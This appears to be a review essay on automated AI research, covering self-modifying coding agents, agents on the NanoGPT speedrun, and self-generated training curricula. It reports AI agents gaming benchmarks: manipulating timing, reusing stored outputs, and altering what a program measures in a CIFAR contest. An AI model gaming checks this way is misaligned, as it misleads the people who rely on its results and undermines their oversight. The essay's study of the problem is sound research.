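The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a pretrained language model with a short program that gives it a command line and a file editor. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

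Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They then tried the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark.

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
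| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The original agent did about equally well on both sets of Polyglot tasks, but the evolved one dropped from 38.0% to 30.7%. Picking the best of many noisy scores probably exaggerated its progress. The remaining gain is large, and much of it carried over to other models. For example, the evolved agents had learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace exact strings, and to make several attempts at a task and have a second model choose among them.

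Zhang and colleagues also tested one variant without self-modification and another without the archive. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so better coding skills didn't lead to better modifications. Progress was quick at first but soon tapered off. The second always modified the latest working agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The full system beat both variants on both benchmarks.

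The archive test is less convincing than the other one because removing the archive also removed selection by score. The variant without an archive had to build on the latest agent even if an earlier one was better. A simple hill climber, which always builds on the best agent so far, would have been a fairer comparison. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent provides some evidence for stepping stones, since it twice includes an agent that scored below its parent. A hill climber would have discarded those two agents, though it might have found another route.

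A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, during which the language model's weights and the procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed. The search therefore improved the software around the model but did not change the model's architecture, learning rule or training tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides the best public record of attempts to improve a training script. Contestants use eight H100 processors to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible. They can change the architecture, the optimizer and most other parts of the script, which originally trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

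In an April 2026 analysis, METR counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024. Training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. With help from Claude Code, a METR researcher sorted the records by where their ideas came from.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 times | A faster attention library |
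| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0 times | Skip connections borrowed from image networks |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6 times | The Muon optimizer |

These factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for about a seventh of the progress. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones, because early contestants could still gain a lot by catching up with published research.

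Muon, the one early invention, became important beyond the contest. It evens out each update to a matrix of weights so that a few strong directions don't dominate. DeepSeek's engineers and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. A small public contest can therefore produce a method that works in very large models, though Muon was invented by people rather than by an automated search.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a human contributor. Hiverge improved distributed training, Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation, and Aster improved a kernel's use of memory. Station changed the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but they looked much like other recent records. Four cases are also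 too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed or how much the human partners had guided the agents.

### Extending a record or catching up with one

Because this information was missing, METR (2026) then ran its own agents. In July, it gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of processors, to improve on record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve.

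To compare agents with people, METR defined an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a human researcher would be expected to achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. From interviews with two prolific contestants and a language model's estimates for the other records, METR concluded that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This put the horizon at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. At $1,000 for each 1%, the horizons would be $120 and $160, respectively, and at $10,000 they would be $14,400 and $9,400.

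Spending more on the agents doesn't solve the problem if they can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and then have few left, while people continue to make progress. METR's setup also wasted money, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, but METR doubts that a more efficient setup would have raised the maximum speed-up.

The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the best two agents' ideas were worth accepting, but those ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He particularly liked a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each training step took. He rejected a trick that froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, because it was too closely fitted to that target. He described most of the agents' changes as "fiddling with knobs". Speed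 could be measured exactly, but someone still had to judge whether a change would be useful elsewhere, a small example of the verifier gap.

Newer models did much better on a related task. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, the AI company ran 18 models a total of 153 times on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Agents could change only the optimizer and related choices, such as the learning-rate schedule and starting weights. They had eight H200 processors, no internet access and, in the longest run, almost nine days. They started with a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. Human contestants had got this down to 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, so it closed

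(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 81.7%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%.

None of the models found a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones. Almost all the models had similar ideas, so the differences between them came mainly from how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run, even when their own bug had caused the failure. Fable 5 and Opus 5 repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that hurt individually but worked together. This resembles a search for stepping stones, but Fable 5 used no archive or novelty score.

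The 81.7% figure measures how well an agent can catch up with people, whereas METR's experiment tested whether agents could surpass them. Prime Intellect's agents had information that a better recipe existed, and their training data probably contained many of its components. The figure also comes from the best run of the best model. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, nearly 8% of the gap, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of at least three runs.

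Agents also beat a human record in an earlier experiment, which Prime Intellect reported in May. Two agents performed about 10,000 training runs on the same task, and Claude Opus reached 2,930 steps when the human record was 2,990. However, one agent could spend hours adjusting the same few settings, and by August contestants had lowered the record by another 390 steps. In a separate test by the startup Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, agents given 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Results on the speedrun depend a great deal on the model, the starting point and the time allowed.

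### Autoresearch and the AutoML objection

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this kind of experiment easy to repeat with a small project called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains it for five minutes on one graphics processor, checks the loss and decides what to try next. In a public offshoot, autoresearch@home, dozens of people and hundreds of their agents collaborated on the same problem.

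Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's system had beaten the community's best result on one benchmark and the records on two others. The system runs many lines of research at once, combines promising ones and checks the results before building on them.

| Benchmark | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, loss in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
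| NanoGPT speedrun, training time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench, score on 235 kernels | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The speedrun record fell by 2.8%. On SOL-ExecBench, where 1.0 is the estimated physical optimum, the system gained 0.055, closing 18% of the remaining gap of 0.301. The autoresearch result is more impressive. The community's best recipe needed about 1.3 times as much training as Recursive's to match the loss that Karpathy's agent had reached overnight.

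Much of what the agents do is similar to AutoML, or automated machine learning, which has long tuned settings and chosen among standard components. In METR's test, for example, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the script, most of them new combinations of a few settings. Ordinary tuning software might have tried similar combinations for much less money.

Unlike AutoML, a coding agent can make changes that nobody listed in advance. A menu like the one in DARTS would not have included GPT-5.5's data loader or the bug that Station found. Recursive also started its system from a plain transformer trained with AdamW. The search lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best, by changing the architecture, attention, optimizer, short-term memory and compiler settings together. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying models may already have learned many of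 these techniques. The search therefore did more than AutoML could, but the result doesn't show that it invented the techniques it combined.

A wider search space also gives agents more opportunities for reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving its purpose. Recursive had to remove minor reward hacks from the community's best autoresearch solution before comparing it with its own. Its own system attempted reward hacks on all three benchmarks, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. The worst cases were on SOL-ExecBench, where some submissions manipulated the timing or reused stored outputs instead of computing new ones. Recursive then made its automatic checks progressively stricter.

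Stronger models don't necessarily cheat less. In July 2026, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* described a similar contest to train an image classifier. All the models tested tried to change what the program measured, and Fable did so more persistently and ingeniously than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Fable also set a genuine record, but nobody could tell how large the improvement was until the hacks were removed.

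### Does the evolutionary machinery still help?

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine surround a language model with procedures for storing candidates and choosing parents. A strong model may not need these procedures, and they may even hinder it. *SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly applies the bitter lesson to make this argument. It studies systems that use a language model to write heuristics, which are fast approximate methods for problems such as planning a route through many cities.

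To compare the systems, they first scored how much of each one people had designed:

AHI = M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q)

M is the number of components that choose which candidate goes to the model next, K is the number of kinds of request to the model, and Q is the total number of requests in a run.

| System | M | K | log₁₀(1 + Q) | AHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 3 | 1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| EoH | 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 8.9 |
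| ReEvo | 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| SimpleEvol | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

SimpleEvol, their own system, has no population. It develops one heuristic at a time and lets the model decide how to improve it.

Zhu and colleagues then ran the systems with ten language models on three problems. They rated each model's intelligence I from four standard benchmarks and measured performance P as roughly 1 divided by the average gap between the heuristic's solutions and the best known ones. For each system, they fitted a straight line

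P ≈ αI + β

and called the slope α its intelligence conversion efficiency (ICE). A steep slope means that a better model leads to much better heuristics. Systems with less human design consistently had a higher ICE, and SimpleEvol had the highest, often by a wide margin.

ICE is biased toward systems that were already close to the optimum, because it uses the reciprocal of the gap. Suppose a better model halves one system's gap from 10% to 5% and another's from 2% to 1%. P rises by 10 for the first system and by 50 for the second. Part of SimpleEvol's advantage may therefore come from better performance overall rather than better use of stronger models. SimpleEvol also found the best heuristics with a majority of the ten models on each problem, which is stronger evidence because that comparison doesn't depend on the slope.

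Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two even simpler alternatives. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many independent programs and the best is kept. The other repeatedly shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favoring the better ones. They mainly compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from Sakana AI, where Risi also works.

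With a budget of $20 per problem, best-of-N matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the sequential method did so on six. Both simple methods won on eight of ten optimization problems. In ten machine learning competitions, the sequential method beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, in six, but best-of-N beat it in only two. The evolutionary systems did no better at designing workflows for mathematics questions. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer beat the workflows these systems found, because the tests used to select those workflows were too noisy.

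How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, every method stopped improving at a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. After the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Gideoni and colleagues describe current systems as a confined form of open-ended search, because people still choose the search space.

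Other evidence favors evolutionary search. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest changes to a NanoGPT script and automatically tested hundreds of them. Their evolutionary search combined ideas that had worked and asked for new ones. With GPT-5, it clearly beat best-of-N when both tested the same number of ideas, up to 240. A search with Claude Opus 4.5 cut the script's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human script at the time needed only 2.1. On a second task, training a small model to answer mathematics questions, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, while the best result by a student in a Stanford course was 68.8%.

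These findings are largely compatible. Best-of-N can't learn from earlier results, so it makes sense that Si and colleagues' search did better. But the sequential method that Gideoni and colleagues tested, like SimpleEvol, also learns from earlier results and is much simpler. Much of the benefit probably comes from seeing what has already been tried, and less from elaborate rules for choosing parents. Nobody has shown that this holds for very long searches, where diversity may matter more. In Si and colleagues' longer runs, only Opus 4.5 kept improving steadily, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 leveled off early.

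Training the model on its results didn't solve this problem. When Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for ideas that worked, its average idea improved but its best idea did not. The model converged on a few simple, easy-to-implement changes, similar to the narrowing Avestimehr and colleagues describe. A higher average is of limited use in research because one excellent idea usually matters more than a hundred adequate ones.

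### From small models to frontier ones

Most of these searches test changes on models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones. Whether the improvements carry over to larger models depends on how their benefits change with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from small transformers and measured how much extra computation the models then needed.

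Most of the tested features made less than a twofold difference individually, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvement over an older type of network was 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual improvements. Successful changes found by an automated search may likewise give a smaller combined gain than their individual results suggest.

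Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining progress to two changes that become more valuable at larger scale. The first was the switch from LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, to transformers, which were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The researchers extrapolate this advantage to about 77 times at the amounts of computation used in 2017. The second was the discovery by Chinchilla's developers that models needed more training data for their size. Together, the two changes explain 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figure relies on a very long extrapolation.

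If the most important improvements are those that help more as models grow, a search that tests every idea at one small size will underrate them. Such a search might still have picked the transformer, which was already ahead in small models. It would probably have missed the Chinchilla result, because the old and new ways of balancing model size against data perform similarly at small scale.

Improvements that don't grow with scale can still be worth having. A method that cuts training costs by 20% in both small and large models saves far more money in the large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent hardly changed with scale in their tests. Muon's spread from the speedrun to frontier models shows that small experiments can find useful optimizers. Tricks that depend on one loss target, such as freezing part of the network just before the run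 ends, have no value outside the speedrun.

An automated search could test each promising idea at several sizes and extrapolate, as the K2 Team did with its data mixtures. Each trial would then take more compute, so the search could explore fewer ideas with the same total compute. Because the speedrun sets a single small target, agents can run thousands of experiments on it, but a record there is only weak evidence of a better way to train a frontier model.

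## Generated tasks and environments against hand-built ones

DiscoRL found better learning rules as its training environments became more varied and difficult, but people had built those environments. Clune's third pillar would have an algorithm build them too. Several research groups have tried this since 2019, first in simulated worlds and then with language models. The main question is whether a curriculum invented by an algorithm has produced general ability that human-chosen tasks did not. A rising score is evidence of this only when compared with the score of the same learner trained on tasks that people chose.

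### AdA's 25 billion tasks

The largest early attempt was DeepMind's agent AdA. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes its training in XLand, a simulated 3D environment. Each task combines a world (terrain and objects) with a game (a goal and some rules). One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. More than 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible. The researchers created a pool of 25 billion by pairing each of 50,000 worlds with each of 500,000 games.

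During training, AdA gets between one and six tries at a task. The world resets between tries but AdA's memory does not, so training favors learning from earlier tries. This is a form of meta-learning in which the weights stay fixed at test time.

Most tasks in the pool are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The curriculum algorithm therefore keeps an archive of tasks with high estimated regret (the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own). It trains AdA on the archive, regularly tries a random new task from the pool, and swaps that task in if its regret is higher than the lowest in the archive. The archived tasks grew more complex over time, although nothing rewarded complexity. AdA did much better on unseen tasks than an agent trained on tasks picked at random from the same pool.

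On 30 hand-built tasks, AdA improved from one try to the next about as quickly as human players did. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed on a task that people could solve by using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

So an algorithm can choose well from a pool of tasks. But people wrote the language of goals and rules that the pool came from, and no comparison included a hand-built curriculum. Agents did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, especially when the network was large. Even so, Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau after about a month partly to the limits of the task space, which only its designers could extend.

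### Borrowing human taste

Clune had no good answer to what an environment generator should be rewarded for. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), with Clune as a senior author, uses a foundation model to make that choice. A rule that rewards learnable tasks can generate endless variations on kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Earlier formulas for what makes a task interesting had also failed, because the search found dull tasks that scored well. A foundation model is trained on a great deal of human writing, and it can predict which of two ideas a person would find more worthwhile.

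Each round of OMNI-EPIC works as follows:

1. The program picks a task from its archive and retrieves the most similar ones, including tasks that agents failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting.
3. A language model writes the task as Python code for a physics simulator, including the reward and a separate test of success. It gets up to five attempts at code that runs.
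4. A second judgment compares the task with its nearest neighbors in the archive and throws it out if it adds too little.
5. An RL agent trains on the task, starting from the agent that solved the most similar earlier one. If it fails, a language model revises the task.

In one run, after one agent had learned to cross a bridge with moving segments and another had crossed a bridge with gaps, the generator proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. Agents in that run solved 16 tasks and failed 6.

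Versions without the archive or without the judgments of interest produced less varied tasks and scored lower on a count of tasks that were new, solved and interesting. That count favors the full system, because a foundation model also decides which tasks count as interesting. The measure of variety, based on how much the tasks' descriptions and code differ, is better evidence. It comes from longer runs in which the researchers skipped training the agents and assumed they could solve every task.

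Although nobody had to define "interesting" for the language model that acts as judge, the model learned what the word means from human writing. OMNI-EPIC therefore still depends on human data and doesn't start from scratch in Clune's sense. Faldor and colleagues searched online for its environments and didn't find the same ones, but they can't rule out that some resemble environments in the model's training data. They suggest that the model's sense of what is interesting might also apply to discoveries far from anything people have made, as an AI-GA would eventually need it to, but they haven't tested this.

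They also did not test for general ability. They trained a separate specialist agent for each task, to control a robot with six possible actions, and offer no evidence that any agent could do another's task.

### A model that sets its own problems

Language models make that comparison easier, because researchers can train one copy of a model on problems it generates and another copy on problems written by people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this with problems about short Python programs. One model proposes the problems and solves them, and the Python interpreter verifies the answers.

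Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, along with the input [4, 9, 2]. The interpreter runs it twice, checks that it gives the same output both times, and stores the program, the input and the output, 4. The solver can then face three kinds of problem:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits. Here [4, 5] would do as well as the original.
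- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden examples.

The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the proposer's reward is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.875 when one is correct, and zero when none are. The formula gives the highest reward for the hardest problems the solver can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty. Training then updates the model in both roles, and the proposer receives some of its earlier problems with an instruction to write something different.

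The loop starts from a single trivial program and needs no other human-written problems. Zhao and colleagues say it could run without even that program. "Absolute zero" describes only this stage, because the starting models had already been through ordinary pretraining.

The best resulting model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size trained on human-curated problems. But the two models had different starting points, so the table compares models with the same starting point.

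| Starting model | Problems used in RL | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| | Self-generated | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| | 57,000 curated, mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| | Self-generated | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| | 22,000 curated, coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| | 484,000 curated, both subjects | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

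When training starts from the general model, the human problems give better results by the same 1.8 points. Starting from the coding model, the self-generated problems give a clearly higher average score, though not a higher score in mathematics. On a third starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, a human-curated set added 4.5 points and self-generated problems added 3.2.

The most striking claim is that training on self-generated coding problems transfers to mathematics. It raised the coding model's mathematics score by 15.2 points, whereas six models trained on curated coding problems gained an average of 0.65. However, four of the six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, close to the self-taught model's final score. The two that started from the same coding model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Compared with those two, the advantage of generated problems is still large,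 but it is about 11 points rather than nearly 15.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning to invent problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new problems, the general model's average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Training the proposer therefore accounts for 1.4 of the 7 points gained.

### Beyond what ordinary training gives

A pretrained model that has had little further training is easy to improve. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the general model averaged 46.7 on the same benchmarks, almost exactly the same as training on self-generated problems. Improving a model that has already had the usual training is harder and more relevant to reaching general AI.

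Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *OpenSIR*, which uses no outside verifier. A single model starts from the question "What is 1+1?" and alternates between writing mathematics problems and solving them. The most common answer among its attempts at a problem counts as correct. For writing a problem, the model earns a reward that is highest when 70% of the attempts agree and drops to zero below 50% or above 90%. It also earns bonuses for problems whose meaning is far from that of every earlier one and for problems that take longer to solve.

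They compared it with Absolute Zero, the similar method R-Zero, and RL on GSM8K and MATH, two human-made sets of about 7,500 problems each. Every method trained on the same number of problems and solutions. The figures are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks and three general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, general | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, general |
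|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 25.6 | 14.3 | 73.8 | 38.0 |
| GSM8K | 28.3 | 15.7 | 73.3 | 37.0 |
| MATH | 27.5 | 15.5 | 74.3 | 38.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 26.7 | 14.1 | 71.8 | 37.3 |
| R-Zero | 27.2 | 14.5 | 71.1 | 36.8 |
| OpenSIR | 29.6 | 17.0 | 76.2 | 42.4 |

Absolute Zero and R-Zero made Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, slightly worse. OpenSIR improved the model, and improved its general reasoning more than its mathematics, although it trained the model only on mathematics problems.

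This result comes closest to a yes to the section's question, but the human-written problems used for comparison were too easy to make it a strong test. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and Qwen3-8B could already solve about 96% of its test questions. A stronger comparison would use harder human-chosen tasks from many subjects, like the mixture NVIDIA used in *ProRL*. No published study compares a self-generated curriculum with such a set on the same model, so there is no good evidence yet that any general ability requires a self-generated curriculum.

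Learning to write problems mattered much more in Kwan and colleagues' work than in Absolute Zero. When they froze the problem-writer in its initial state, the Llama model's mathematics score dropped to 25.9, which eliminated almost all of the gain. The results probably differ because the problem-writer in Absolute Zero, even when it wasn't trained to write problems, was still the current model and improved along with the solver, while a frozen one falls behind.

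### Why the loops stall

The published loops in which a model sets itself problems have so far tended to stop improving, although in principle the problems could keep getting harder forever. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) attributes this to the usual reward, which depends only on how often the solver succeeds. Because that reward doesn't measure whether a problem is useful, the quality of the problems declines during training and learning levels off.

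R-Zero shows how severe this problem can be. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero averaged 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks after three rounds and 42.9 after five. R-Diverse, a variant designed to keep the problems varied, was still improving after five rounds and reached 52.6. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer stagnates early, and that forcing it to produce more varied problems raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average by 4.4 points. In OpenSIR, removing the bonus for unfamiliar problems cut the number of distinct mathematical concepts from 5,914 to 3,328 and the mathematics score from 29.6 to 26.8, below the score achieved with GSM8K.

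Difficulty alone is a poor guide to variety. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) points out that a curriculum can appear to get harder while it keeps returning to problems with the same structure. Generated math problems can therefore have the same limitation as generated obstacle courses that only get bumpier.

The other common failure is generating bad problems. Without a verifier, disagreement among the solver's answers may mean that a question is hard or that it is broken. When Kwan and colleagues lowered the minimum agreement from 50% to 10%, GPT-5 agreed with the reference answer on only 42% of the problems, down from 71%. The solver's score fell to 26.0, barely above the untrained model's.

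*Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that a strict filter on the problems that enter training matters more than an accurate reward for solving them. With the filter, training stayed stable under every reward the researchers tried, even one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. None of those rewards prevented collapse without the filter. Absolute Zero uses the Python interpreter as such a filter, but one is much harder to build for history or management. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the results, and describes collapse as the default outcome when either the filter or the reward fails.

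Some of these loops may keep improving. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools through self-generated tasks, the highest-capacity model was still improving steadily after five rounds. Absolute Zero's 3-billion-parameter model leveled off on the kinds of problem it trained on, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving past 200 training steps. However, larger models may just take longer to run out of useful problems. Five rounds is a short run, and Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenSIR also levels off with long enough training.

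### What developers of large models use

Frontier developers mix synthetic RL tasks with material that paid professionals write. The outlines that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are too general to show what share of their tasks is generated or how much they spend on hand-built environments.

A synthetic task may be a person's idea. If an engineer decides that a model needs practice at repairing software, writes a template, and has another model fill it in a million times, the curriculum is still designed by hand and only its production is automated. Similarly, Yang and colleagues define the retreat of human supervision by the recurring work that people no longer do, so people may still supply the objectives, starting data, tools, safety limits and independent audits. They also warn that generated environments are useful only if actions in them have the same consequences as in the real setting,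 which somebody has to check.

In *Tool-R0*, a model trained first on self-generated tasks and then on human data did better than models trained on only one of them, which suggests why developers would want to use both. If this holds at larger scale, self-generated curricula will probably become another stage of the hand-designed pipeline.

### Learned worlds

Simulators and interpreters limit a generator to what their programmers built. A learned world model avoids this limit by predicting what the agent will see next, given what it does. This already works within single environments. DreamerV3, the RL algorithm in OMNI-EPIC, learns a model of its environment and trains the agent on experience generated by that model.

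Hughes and colleagues hoped to extend this to many worlds. In 2024 they suggested Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates playable environments, and OpenAI's video generator Sora as training grounds. They argued that such systems, combined with a learned reward model, could supply a far larger and more realistic range of tasks than hand-written simulators do. Faldor and colleagues noted at the time that the work on Genie concentrated on creating levels and did not train agents in them or adjust the difficulty to an agent's progress.

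World models would give agents more environments to practice in, but would still need human input. A model trained on recorded video learns the kinds of scene that people chose to film or play. An agent that trains in the model for long enough may also learn to exploit its mistakes, just as speedrun agents exploited flaws in their benchmarks. And generating a realistic environment, such as a kitchen, doesn't supply a worthwhile task to do there, so the generator still needs some way of selecting what is worth learning.

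### More tasks or new kinds of task

Most of these systems generate many tasks of a kind that people had already defined. AdA's 10⁴⁰ possible tasks all involve moving and combining objects under one set of rules, which is why AdA failed when it had to use an object as a tool. Absolute Zero can write any deterministic program, but the tasks it builds from these programs are always of the same three types.

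New kinds of task appear to help more than additional tasks of an old kind. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model on deduction problems only, its average score fell 3.5 points, from 46.8 to 43.3, so the two other kinds of problem added more than twice as much as training the proposer did. *ProRL* also supports this, since NVIDIA's model gained most on types of puzzle that it had been bad at. These results support Clune's view that a generator able to invent new kinds of task would be very valuable, but people supplied the new kinds in both studies.

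OMNI-EPIC comes closest to a real exception. None of its three starting tasks contained moving objects, yet it went on to propose tasks with moving platforms, buttons, levers and deliveries. OpenSIR moved from arithmetic and algebra to calculus, optimization and statistics without anyone listing those subjects for it. In both cases, though, the kinds of task that were new to the curriculum used familiar human ideas that were already in the language model's pretraining data.

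The distinction matters less in formal mathematics. "Prove this statement" is a single kind of task, but the statements can come from any branch of mathematics, even one nobody has developed yet, and the same proof checker works for all of them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes systems in which one model proposes conjectures and another tries to prove them. Such a pair could make a lot of progress without inventing a new kind of task, as long as something keeps the conjectures from becoming trivial variations on one another.

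## AI systems that do AI research, and which thesis they support

Models from hand-designed pipelines now help redesign those pipelines. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 90% of the work met a looser definition, in which Claude does large chunks under close human direction. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

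The two routes therefore overlap. Supporters of either can claim the result because the AI-GA thesis can mean any of three claims of very different strength.

### Three strengths of the thesis

| Claim | Starting point | What automation has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch | Simple search rules and a great deal of computation | Produce general AI without learning from human data |
| Head-start | A model pretrained on human data | Choose most of the designs, data and tasks that lead from there to general AI |
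| Contribution | A pretrained model and a staff of human researchers | Do a useful share of the research |

Evolution produced general intelligence without any human writing to learn from, so it directly supports only the claim that an algorithm can produce general AI from scratch. No system has come close to doing this. POET started with untrained walkers and flat ground, but it produced better walkers rather than general AI.

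The head-start claim is about who makes the important design choices once a capable model exists. Systems such as OMNI-EPIC and the Darwin Gödel Machine are early attempts to automate those choices, but each automates only one part of the design. To confirm the claim, automated search would have to get from a pretrained model to general AI sooner than human researchers using the same model.

AI systems already contribute to AI research, but this doesn't favor either route, because supporters of scaling expect it too. If Claude fixes a bug in a training script, the pipeline is still hand-designed as long as people chose its architecture, objective and tasks.

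### Clune's turn to human data

In 2019 Clune was mostly making the from-scratch claim, although he also suggested letting an environment generator use the internet. His later course slides give human data the central role. In *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, he asks whether anyone can build an AI-GA "without a planet-sized computer". He answers yes, because AI can build on "giant human datasets". He adds that meta-learning from scratch could solve the problem in theory, but "it might take forever".

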